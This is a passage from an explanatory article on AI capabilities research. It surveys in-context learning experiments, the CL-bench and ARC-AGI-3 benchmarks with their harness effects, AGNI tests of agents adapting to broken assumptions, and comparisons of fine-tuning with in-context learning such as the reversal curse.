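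All of this is hard to apply precisely to a large language model, because outsiders rarely know what was in its training data. Even a task that never appears in the complete data could still have had a nonzero probability of appearing, as the paper acknowledges.

### Encoding a structure without using it

A task can be out of reach even when all its parts are familiar. The previous section described how Park and colleagues made a grid of unrelated words appear in a model's activations. Lepori and colleagues asked whether models could use such a grid. They tested four open models: Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. They arranged the words on grids of 16 or 25 squares, or in lines of 16 or 25 words. The prompt contained a random walk through the grid or random pairs of neighbours from the line.

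They first asked the models only for a valid next word. The models reliably gave one when the walk was at the start of their own answer and they only had to continue it, but they struggled when the same walk was in the user's message. In that case, only an instruction and a few formatting tokens came between the walk and the answer. The models' activations reflected the grid about equally well either way.

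The main test required the models to apply a rule that was never written out. Suppose one column of the grid reads "apple", "bird", "sand", "math" from top to bottom. After the walk, the model sees examples of a rule such as "move two squares down", so that "apple" leads to "sand", and must then apply the rule to a word that was not in the examples. The words are connected only by their positions in the grid, so the model has to use the grid.

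On the 4-by-4 grid, accuracy was about 40% both for moving one square and for moving two. The one-square result is barely better than guessing, because the answer is always a word that appeared next to the given word in the walk. A model that picked one of these neighbours at random would be right 33% of the time on the 4-by-4 grid, 31% on the 5-by-5 grid and a little over half the time on the lines. The two-square result reflects some real ability, since a neighbour is never the right answer for that move.

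The models could work out the rule much more easily when the prompt listed the position of every word, and some then scored over 75% on the 4-by-4 grid. Without that list, neither longer walks nor worked demonstrations of the whole task raised scores to the same level. One clue to the difficulty is that the activation vectors for the words reflected the grid less faithfully in the examples of the rule than during the walk.

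Lepori and colleagues then tested four reasoning models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some did fairly well on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models scored almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid, so again they could apply the rule. They could often say that a walk came from a 4-by-4 or 5-by-5 grid, but the researchers didn't mark them on whether they knew where each word belonged. The models still fell short of full accuracy when told the size of the grid and that the examples linked positions to positions.

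Restricting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of written reasoning generally lowered its scores, but turning reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes raised that model's scores sharply. The researchers suggest that Flash may then have relied on its activations instead of on faulty written steps.

A person with pencil and paper could rebuild the grid by listing each word's neighbours, so the walk contains enough information. The models' failure suggests that a clear map in a model's activations does not prove that the model understands its environment. But all eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and the stronger reasoning models of late 2026 might rebuild the grid more reliably.

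### New knowledge in long documents

CL-bench, introduced in the first section, is closer to practical work. Dou and colleagues, at Tencent and Fudan University, had experts write its 500 documents, which took about 20 hours each. The documents average about 10,000 tokens and run up to 65,000. About half of the tasks build on the answers to earlier ones.

| Category | Tasks | What a context might contain | GPT-5.1 | Average of ten models |
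|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge reasoning | 663 | The laws of an invented country | 25.3% | 18% |
| Rule system application | 566 | The rules of a new game | 23.7% | 17% |
| Procedural task execution | 471 | A product manual | 23.8% | 19% |
| Empirical discovery and simulation | 199 | Experimental measurements | 18.1% | 12% |

GPT-5.1 scored highest overall at 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1%. The newer GPT-5.2 scored 18.1%, partly because it lost track of long arguments and broke rules stated in the documents. In most failed answers, models had overlooked or misapplied something in the document. More reasoning helped GPT-5.1 only slightly, raising its score from 21.2% to 23.7%.

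These scores understate the quality of the answers, because an answer counts only if it meets all of a task's criteria, and tasks have 16.6 on average. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual criteria but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. It missed a single criterion on another 281 tasks. If it had an independent 76% chance of meeting each criterion, it would have solved only about 1% of tasks with 16 criteria, so its mistakes must be concentrated in certain tasks.

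In three quarters of these near misses, the model got the facts right but broke a local convention. In one example, a document describes how to log events and requires the exact label "Sequence_Gap_Warning" whenever a number is missing. An answer that reports the missing number but omits the label fails. The request usually doesn't mention such requirements, although nearly all of them can be traced to the document.

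Zhong and colleagues tried twelve existing methods for searching documents or checking answers, and none scored more than a percentage point higher than giving GPT-5.1 the whole document. In their own method, the model lists the document's requirements, writes an answer, checks it against the list and repairs it. This raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.1%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1% to 22.3%, and the smaller Qwen3.5-27B's from 14.1% to 19.4%. When the list came from a different task, the score fell below its starting point. The lists covered 94% of the local requirements that the graders used, so the harder part seems to be meeting all of them at once.

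Further training helps small models a little. *Context-CoT* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on artificial examples of reasoning about documents, which raised their scores by about four points each, to 12.9% and 7.6%. This training improves how a model uses its context, so changing the weights can shift the limits of in-context learning.

A companion benchmark, *CL-bench Life* (2026), replaces expert documents with 405 everyday contexts such as group chats, notes and fitness logs. GPT-5.4 did best with 19.3%, and ten models averaged 13.8%. In group chats, the models often mixed up the participants. Scores on the original CL-bench fell as inputs grew longer, but length mattered little here, so poor results don't come only from long inputs. Developers have since released stronger models than any scored here.

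The empirical tasks, which are the hardest, require a model to find a pattern in data or work out how a simulated system behaves, while the other categories ask it to apply rules stated in the document. Strict marking does not explain the difficulty, because GPT-5.1 also met fewer of the individual criteria on these tasks, 70% compared with 80% for domain knowledge. Lepori and colleagues found a similar difference with their grids, which models could use far better from a description than from a walk. CL-bench supplies all the evidence in advance, whereas in interactive tests such as ARC-AGI-3 a model must collect it by acting.

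## How do models perform in environments they have not met before?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games with no instructions and no stated goal. Players must work out each game by playing it, and they score higher for using fewer actions. The best AI models scored below 1% in March 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% that November. A second test, AGNI, starts from tasks that a model can often do already and, without announcing it, changes something the usual method relies on. Models fail far more often on the changed tasks, even though the goal is the same and a solution still exists.

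### Learning a game by playing it

The ARC Prize Foundation describes the design of its benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses one action. Depending on the game, the choices include up to five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The player has to discover what the actions do, which shapes on the grid are objects and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones require the player to combine what they learned earlier.

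The games rely only on "core knowledge", a term from developmental psychology for basic concepts that people don't need to be taught. These include the ideas that objects persist and collide, shapes can be symmetrical or lie inside one another, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". This reduces the advantage of having read a great deal, but the games are still built from human concepts, which limits what they can show about non-human settings.

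Anyone can play 25 of the games. Another 55 are "semi-private" and used to test models over the internet, and the last 55 are fully private and used for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics. To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them while being at most half as long as two separate programs, which would suggest that the games were too similar.

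The foundation also tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public, with ten people per game. It kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. This is what the foundation means when it says humans can solve 100% of the environments. However, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

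### Scoring efficiency

The scoring follows a definition of intelligence that François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, proposed in 2019: efficiency in acquiring skills. A person who plays Go decently after a few dozen games has learned more from each game than a program that plays brilliantly after millions. A test of skill alone would miss this difference, because enough practice or training data can make up for slow learning.

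ARC-AGI-3 measures experience by the number of actions a player takes. The human baseline for a level, h, is the median number of actions among the testers who completed it. An agent that completes the level in a actions scores

S = (h / a)².

Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, level l has weight l, so the score for the game is

(1 × S_1 + 2 × S_2 + … + n × S_n) / (1 + 2 + … + n).

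Suppose a game has six levels, each with a human baseline of 20 actions. An agent completes the first four levels in 20 actions each, takes 40 on the fifth and never completes the sixth. It scores 100% on each of the first four, (20/40)² = 25% on the fifth and 0% on the sixth. Each level is weighted by its number, so the agent's score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) / 21, or about 54%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus that can offset slower levels, but the game score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 15/21, or 71%.

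Because the ratio is squared, an agent that completed every level with twice as many actions as the baseline would score only 25%. Very low scores, however, do reflect failure to complete levels. The foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so any completed level earns at least (1/5)² = 4%. An agent that scores below 1% overall must therefore have failed levels worth more than three quarters of the total weight.

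The benchmark counts only the actions an agent takes in the game. The agent can reason for as long as it likes before each move, or run code, without penalty. The score therefore reflects how much a player learns from each interaction, regardless of how much computation it uses.

### Early failures

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.5%. Two newer models did no better in the spring, when GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of these two models to find out why for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

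Most often, the models identified what an action did but not how it helped reach the game's goal. In one game, the player must turn and dip a bucket to reproduce a painted target. By its fourth step, Opus 4.7 had identified that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had seen another pour the paint. It never combined the two into a plan and scored 0%.

The models also mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, and wasted its actions testing rules that didn't apply. The Bayesian predictor in the previous section fails in the same way on tasks outside its training.

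Even completing a level could leave a model with a false theory of how the game worked. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

Opus 4.7 tended to settle early on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often generated the right idea among several others but then did not use it.

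### Why retained reasoning matters

In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. This puzzled its developers at OpenAI, because it had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. They traced much of the low score to the harness.

Before each move, a reasoning model writes private notes to interpret the board and plan. The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness deleted these notes after every action and kept only the moves, the boards and the model's short visible replies. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI reran the public games but kept the private reasoning and used compaction, which replaces old material with a summary. With the same weights, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and used a sixth as many output tokens.

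In the lamp game, such a harness keeps the record that lamps 1 and 2 came on after the model pressed red. But it discards the conclusion that red flips those two lamps, and the plan to try green next, unless the model has put them in its reply. The model must then work them out again before every move. In a game with many rules and long plans, it may fail to do so, or reach a different conclusion each time. Retaining the reasoning keeps these inferences in the context as statements, a form that was also easier for models to use in Lepori and colleagues' grid experiments.

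Training probably adds to the effect. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation, so a harness that deletes that reasoning puts them in an unfamiliar situation.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. It now publishes results from two setups. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward visible notes. The "provider adapter" also retains the model's private reasoning and uses compaction, as the developer's own products do.

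### From 7.8% to 100%

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how a new model did under both conditions in September. On the semi-private games, GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The results at different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts, help to explain the difference:

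| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly affects performance, because the model can build on its earlier reasoning and needs little more at each turn. With the standard harness, the model has to reconstruct the game each time, and more effort helps from "low" upwards. Oddly, it does better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning reasons in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting, costing about $19,000 instead of $41,000 at high effort.

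At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model has worked out a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games. The conditions were not identical, because the human testers had no scratch pad.

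Astra's notes were unusually compact. It invented a shorthand for each game, much like "red flips 1 and 2" for the lamps, to record where objects were, what each control did and which steps came next. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", was a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms in order. Another recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, whether the player was carrying anything and which way it was facing.

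ARC Prize also let Astra write and run code in a separate harness called PRO-LONG. In a maze with guards, the model first wrote a program to find its way, then added programs for combat and for moving patrols. It wrote another to compare its predictions with what happened on the board.

Other developers have since caught up when they use their own settings. The figures below come from ARC Prize's publications and the results it released on December 4, which Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*.

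| Model | Released or tested in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7%* |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

*ARC Prize's *Results* lists this score without naming the harness. It is presumably the adapter, given the lower standard score.

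Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter. Some models score close to zero. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from October, scored 2.8%. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4% in the same month, although it solved 57.5% of the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the benchmark.

### Is it the model or the harness?

Astra's near-perfect result reflects both its harness and its weights, although *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes it to the harness. The harness accounts for the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%, because both runs used the same model. But GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features, retained reasoning and compaction, in OpenAI's July test and reached only 38.3% on the easier public games, so the rest of the improvement must come largely from Astra's weights. The adapter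 also contains no hints about the games; it preserves what the model itself has worked out.

Some harnesses give more direct help. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness called Schema, which requires the model to write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games. The same model has therefore scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the same games with no change in its weights. The comparison slightly overstates Schema's advantage, because games that scored below 80 got a second run at a higher setting and the better result counted.

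Results on the public games also need care because anyone can study the games in advance. To show this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human solutions. A harness can also work on some games but not others. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. NVIDIA (2026) announced that its agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, but the two scores appear to come from different sets of games. The 30% matches ARC Prize's official result on hidden games, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists NVIDIA's system among those tested on the public set.

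### How much did training before the test contribute?

ARC Prize's competition gives cleaner evidence of learning during the test, because entries run on a single graphics processor for nine hours, without internet access, on unpublished games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It uses a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights, and trains no weights on the test games. The agents test their hypotheses with short runs of actions, then save confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts in files that outlast the context window.

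One of the entries Frieder selected for final judging switched to a second set of weights after six hours. Those weights came from earlier reinforcement learning, so they contained no lessons from the games in progress. The system learned about each game only from its context and its own notes. In earlier ARC competitions, by contrast, the best systems often updated a model's weights on each test puzzle.

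Tufa Labs finished first in the final ranking with 72.56%, but the competition's largest award for ARC-AGI-3, a $700,000 grand prize, remains unclaimed. In June, when it was already leading, the company told ARC Prize (2026) that handmade tools had hurt its model, while better base models and showing the model the board as an image had helped. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* goes further and argues that perception, not planning, determines scores. ARC Prize disagrees, because Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game with the same input format. Perception may still be the main obstacle for smaller models.

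A model that learns during the test may also have been heavily prepared for it. Developers can generate large numbers of similar games and train a model to solve them, and the foundation suspects that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles. It noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 has been public since March, and people and AI models had played over a million games by May, so a model released in September could well have trained on imitations of its games.

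Such training could have taught a model how these games tend to work, so that it tries each key, looks for the object that moves and expects the second level to add a mechanic, though it could not have put the rules of a hidden game into the weights. A new game would then be much closer to a new instance of a known task than it was for the models that mistook it for Tetris. More general training, such as practice at long programming tasks, could also explain the rise. Outsiders can't separate these explanations using published scores, because they don't know what the developers trained on.

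Of the four grades of novelty, the hidden games reach at most new combinations of familiar concepts, because their designers limited them to core knowledge. ARC Prize doesn't treat a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. According to Faisal, its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, will focus on tasks that require new ideas.

### When a familiar method stops working

A player in ARC-AGI-3 knows from the start that the rules are unknown, whereas people at work more often find that a rule they relied on no longer holds. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests the second situation with AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection). It studies models that type commands in a computer terminal to process files, install software or train small models.

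A task has an instruction, a computer environment and a program that checks the result. Suppose the agent has to produce a file, and the usual solution saves it in a folder called "workspace". AGNI makes that folder read-only. The instruction and the check stay the same, and nobody tells the agent about the change. The agent has to notice that saving failed, find out why, and either restore its write permission or finish the task in another legitimate way.

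AGNI builds these changes automatically:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task several times.
2. The same model examines the attempts to find out what they took for granted.
3. It proposes changes to what the agent observes, how it can act, what it is allowed to do or how the environment responds.
4. It builds the changed environment and a new solution. AGNI keeps the change only if the old solution fails, the new one works and GPT-5.5 succeeds at least once without being shown the solution.

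Let P_base be a model's success rate on the original tasks and P_novel its rate on the changed ones. The adaptation gap is

Δ_adapt = P_base − P_novel.

The researchers also ran a version in which the instruction describes the change but not how to deal with it. If P_disc is the success rate with this disclosure, the fraction of the gap that it recovers is

(P_disc − P_novel) / (P_base − P_novel).

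For example, if a model falls from 90% to 60% and rises to 81% when told about the change, the gap is 30 points and the model recovers 70% of it.

Singh and colleagues tested seven models, with five attempts at each task. These are the results on the largest of their three test sets, which has 140 pairs of tasks:

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Adaptation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
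| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 |

On the other two sets, the average fell from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%. A model's skill at the original tasks did not reliably predict how well it adapted. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 before the change and 13 points worse after it.

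The gap can understate the loss for a model that started with a low score. On the hardest set, Mistral-Large-3 fell 14 points from 21%, losing two thirds of its successes, while GPT-5.5 fell 9 points from 89%, losing about a tenth. GPT-5.5 also had an advantage because AGNI kept only changes that GPT-5.5 could overcome. Since the researchers chose tasks to cover a range of difficulty, the averages don't estimate how often agents would fail after ordinary software updates.

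### Noticing, diagnosing and revising

Telling the models about the change recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, and between 59% and 82% for individual models. So most of the loss came from having to discover the change, and the rest from having to work around it. But discovering a change involves more than seeing an error message. Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the attempts on changed tasks, to find out how far each model got:

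| Stage | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that something had changed | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised its strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised a change equally often. Once GPT-5.5 recognised a change, it nearly always finished the task, so most of its failures came from missing the change. Grok-4.20 failed as often because it recognised a change but didn't diagnose it as because it missed the change altogether. Weaker models tended to repeat the failed command or give up early. They took less than one extra turn on changed tasks, compared with 1.4 to 2.2 for the stronger models.

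More reasoning usually helped. GPT-5.4-mini's success on changed tasks rose from 41.5% at low effort to 61.9% at high effort. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and slightly worse at high effort.

The researchers then tried to teach the skill to a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning. They compared training on ordinary tasks with training on an equally large mixture in which half the environments contained changes. One version of the mixture included the same tasks with and without a change. They also tried having the model label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. The last column gives the gap as a share of the original success rate.

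| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 80% |
| Ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 80% |
| Mixture of different tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 51% |
| Same tasks with and without changes | 59.8% | 29.5% | 51% |
| Same tasks, with labelled actions | 64.3% | 37.9% | 41% |

Ordinary training made the model more capable but just as brittle. It still lost four fifths of its successes when the environment changed. Training on changed environments cut that loss considerably without harming performance on the original tasks. Rewarding particular sequences of labels added at most one percentage point, and one such reward lowered success on changed tasks to 25.1%.

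The test tasks were new to the model, but they came from the same collection as the training tasks, and the same pipeline had made the changes. On a different collection, success on changed tasks rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%. Part of what the model learned may have been what kinds of change to expect, much as a model trained on imitations of ARC-AGI-3 games might learn what to expect from the real ones.

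### Discovering rules and noticing that they have failed

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games and completed 74.5% of AGNI's changed tasks. The scores use different scales, and the ARC-AGI-3 harness deleted the model's reasoning, but the contrast is still striking. In a terminal, the model can draw on a vast amount of text about commands, permissions and error messages. When an assumption fails there, it can often identify the cause from what it already knows, whereas in an unfamiliar game it has to work out an explanation from scratch.

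In a familiar environment, an agent can easily mistake a wrong assumption for knowledge. An agent using a computer that seems ordinary has no reason to check whether a folder is writable, whereas an unexplained game prompts it to explore. The same mistake can occur within a game. When Opus 4.7 carried its teleporting theory into the second level, it relied on a rule that had apparently worked, as an agent does when it repeats a failed command.

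Some methods that help with discovery should therefore also help with revision. Schema has a model check its program against the record of the game, and Astra wrote code to compare its predictions with the board. An agent that ran such checks constantly would see a mismatch as soon as a rule stopped working. It would still have to diagnose the cause, which Grok-4.20 often failed to do.

Singh and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra or any of the other models that have nearly solved ARC-AGI-3, so it is unknown whether those models are also better at noticing broken assumptions. Their ARC-AGI-3 scores are not enough to tell, because the games' mechanics are deterministic, and a player who has correctly worked out what a key does never has to notice a change in its function.

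## What do models learn from weight updates that they do not learn from context, and the reverse?

The systems that solved ARC-AGI-3 learned each game from their context and notes, while their weights stayed fixed. Training a model on the same experience can teach it something different. A model can usually draw more conclusions from a fact in its context than from the same fact learned through training. But training can teach a model tasks that it fails to learn from context, and it works even on an untrained network.

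### Copying examples and learning by trial

Imitation of examples and reinforcement learning both change the probability of particular outputs, but the outputs come from different places.

In imitation, someone supplies an example, and y* is its next token. The update is the gradient step from the first section, written for a single token:

θ ← θ + η∇log p_θ(y* | c).

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own output y. If r is the reward for it and b is the average reward for attempts at the same task, a simple version of the update is

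θ ← θ + η(r − b)∇log p_θ(y | c).

Outputs that do better than average become more likely, and those that do worse become less likely.

Suppose a model playing the lamp game gives red a probability of 60%, green 30% and blue 10%, and the example shows blue. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can treat the three scores that go into the softmax as the weights. The gradient is 1 − p for the button in the example and −p for each of the others, where p is the probability the model gave that button. A step of size 1 therefore raises blue's score by 0.9 and lowers red's by 0.6 and green's by 0.3, which raises the probability of blue from 10% to 31%. If blue had already been at 90%, its score would have risen by only 0.1, because training changes little when the model already predicts the answer.

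Reinforcement learning takes the same step if the model presses blue itself and earns one point more than average. Because the model chooses its own presses, it can find behaviour that no example shows. Suppose every record of the game shows a win with red, green, blue, green. Imitation makes these four presses more likely. A model trained with reinforcement learning will sometimes try something else. If shorter wins earn a higher reward and the model happens to win by pressing red and then blue, the update makes that two-press win more likely.

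The model has to produce the behaviour by chance before it can be rewarded for it. If it wins a game only once in a million attempts, it needs a million attempts, on average, to get its first reward. A reward is also a single number for a whole attempt, whereas an example provides a target for every token.

Both kinds of update directly train the model only on outputs that appear in the examples or that it has tried, not on the many other things a training text may imply.

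### The same facts in context and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two routes in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They taught Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either by putting the training documents in its context or by fine-tuning it on them for 200 to 1,000 steps. They then tested whether the model could draw conclusions that followed from the documents but did not appear in them.

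| Training material | Example of a test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 sentences about fictional celebrities | Name the person who fits a description | Nearly perfect in context, near zero after fine-tuning |
| 100 comparisons of nonsense things, each repeated ten times | From "femp are more dangerous than glon", infer that glon are less dangerous than femp | Context better, by a smaller margin |
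| 69 pairs of premises | From "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon", infer that all troff are yomp | Context much better, fine-tuning somewhat above chance |
| 2,200 short articles about 110 invented categories | Reverse or combine facts from different articles | Context moderately better |

The first row is an example of what Berglund and colleagues named the "reversal curse" in 2024. A model fine-tuned on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" can complete that sentence, but it fails when asked who directed the film. The test offered four names, so random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. The fine-tuned model did worse because it chose names that had come after a description in its training data, whatever the question.

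This happens because training on the sentence raises the probability of the film given the name, p(film | name), but the question requires p(name | film), which does not appear in the loss. When the sentence is in the context, attention may let the model answer, because it can match the film's title in the question to the title in the sentence and retrieve the linked name.

The fine-tuned model did score above chance on reversals in the articles about invented categories, where other facts often supported the reversed one. But context helped very little when the articles gave only one fact about a category, and replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words lowered in-context accuracy considerably. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse in context than after fine-tuning.

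Lampinen and colleagues then used the model's ability to draw inferences from context to improve its training data. They prompted a language model to rephrase and reverse each sentence. They also gave it the entire training set and one document, and asked for everything that followed from that document. When they added these inferences to the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model did about as well on the celebrities as the model with the facts in context, and often did better on the invented categories.

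Splitting the expanded documents into single sentences also helped. If a document has already stated a fact, the model can easily predict a later paraphrase of it, so training on the paraphrase barely changes the weights.

This remedy moves conclusions from context into weights, but it requires extra computation in advance. It also works only for conclusions that a person or model draws before training.

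### Does training in both directions cure the reversal curse?

Most language models learn to predict text from left to right, so training them in both directions might solve the problem. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested two ways to do this. The first was masked language modelling, which hides some words and trains a model to predict them from the words on both sides. The second kept an ordinary left-to-right model but put a copy of each sentence with words missing before the full sentence, so the model had to fill the gaps.

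The training data included many facts in both orders, to show that the relations could be reversed, but included the test facts in only one order.

| Test | Ordinary training | Masked language modelling | Copy with gaps | Either method, first item never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple relations | About 0% | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | About 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | About 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

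In the last two rows, the researchers used BERT-Large, an older model with 340 million weights, for masked language modelling and the much larger Gemma 3 4B for the copies with gaps. The difference between those columns may therefore come from the difference between the models.

In the last column, where the researchers never hid the first item in a sentence, such as the celebrity's name, the models could not reverse any facts. So the methods work because they train the model to predict the name from the description, which is nearly the same as training on the reversed sentence.

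The models' activations support this interpretation. The activations for a fact were far from those for its reverse, as if the model had stored two separate facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for a consistent change in activations from any fact to its reverse, but a linear classifier could not distinguish these changes from the changes between a fact and certain other facts. A more complicated link between the two directions is still possible, but there is little evidence that the models store a single fact that they can use in both directions.

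### Latent learning

The reversal curse may be one case of a broader failure of latent learning, which *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) defines as learning information that is irrelevant to the present task but may be useful later. The term comes from experiments in which rats explored a maze when neither hungry nor thirsty, and later ran straight to the food or water when they needed it.

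The researchers first tested this with 4,096 codebooks, each of which assigns a code symbol to each of 40 input symbols. Suppose codebook 17 turns "a" into "x", "b" into "q" and "c" into "m". The training data contain this list, along with many messages encoded with it, but none of those messages uses "c" unencoded. After training, the model could:

- recite the whole list, including the entry for "c", when given the codebook's number;
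- encode new messages made of "a" and "b" without seeing the list;
- encode messages containing "c" when the list was in its context.

But the model almost always failed to encode "c" without the list in its context, because it could not combine the information and the skill it already had.

Retrieval solved the problem in a second version, where the model received earlier training documents in its context. At least one was relevant, and the rest were mostly distractors. The model then encoded the held-out symbols well, and a similar model could reverse held-out facts. Irrelevant documents did not help, and neither did training on larger batches. A stored episode keeps the original information intact, so the model can use it for a purpose nobody had in mind during training.

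The same weakness appeared in agents that moved through mazes. Each maze had 20 objects, and 15 of them served as goals during training. The agents often passed the other five but never had to go to them. Whether trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning, the agents did badly when one of these five became the goal. Agents trained by reinforcement learning can discover new ways to reach a goal, but they get no reward for remembering the way to something else. Retrieving earlier episodes helped both kinds of agent, but they remained much worse at reaching the new goals than the old ones.

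These experiments used "oracle" retrieval, meaning that the researchers made sure a relevant document was in the context. A real system has to find such a document among everything it has stored, which can be hard when the new task looks nothing like the old one.

The model also had to learn how to use what it retrieved. Some training documents placed a fact next to its reverse, or a codebook next to a message encoded with it. When the researchers removed these documents, accuracy with retrieval fell to about 12% on reversals and 6% on codebooks. Models therefore learn to use context flexibly through weight updates.

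### Similar accuracy, different rules

A model may learn different things from context and from weight updates even when its scores are similar. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B pairs of whole numbers below 100, each labelled "Baz" or "Rud". If we plot each pair as a point, a straight line separates the two labels. The model received up to 200 examples of each label, either in its context or as fine-tuning data, and had to label all 10,000 possible pairs.

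Accuracy rose at a similar rate with in-context learning and fine-tuning, but the errors differed. In context, the model tended to give a pair the same label as an example that shared one of its numbers. It also favoured rules close to "which number is larger?", which corresponds to a line at 45 degrees. Its answers implied a line that was too steep when the true line was at 30 degrees and too shallow when it was at 60 degrees. Fine-tuning also did better at some angles than others, but its bias towards 45 degrees was weaker.

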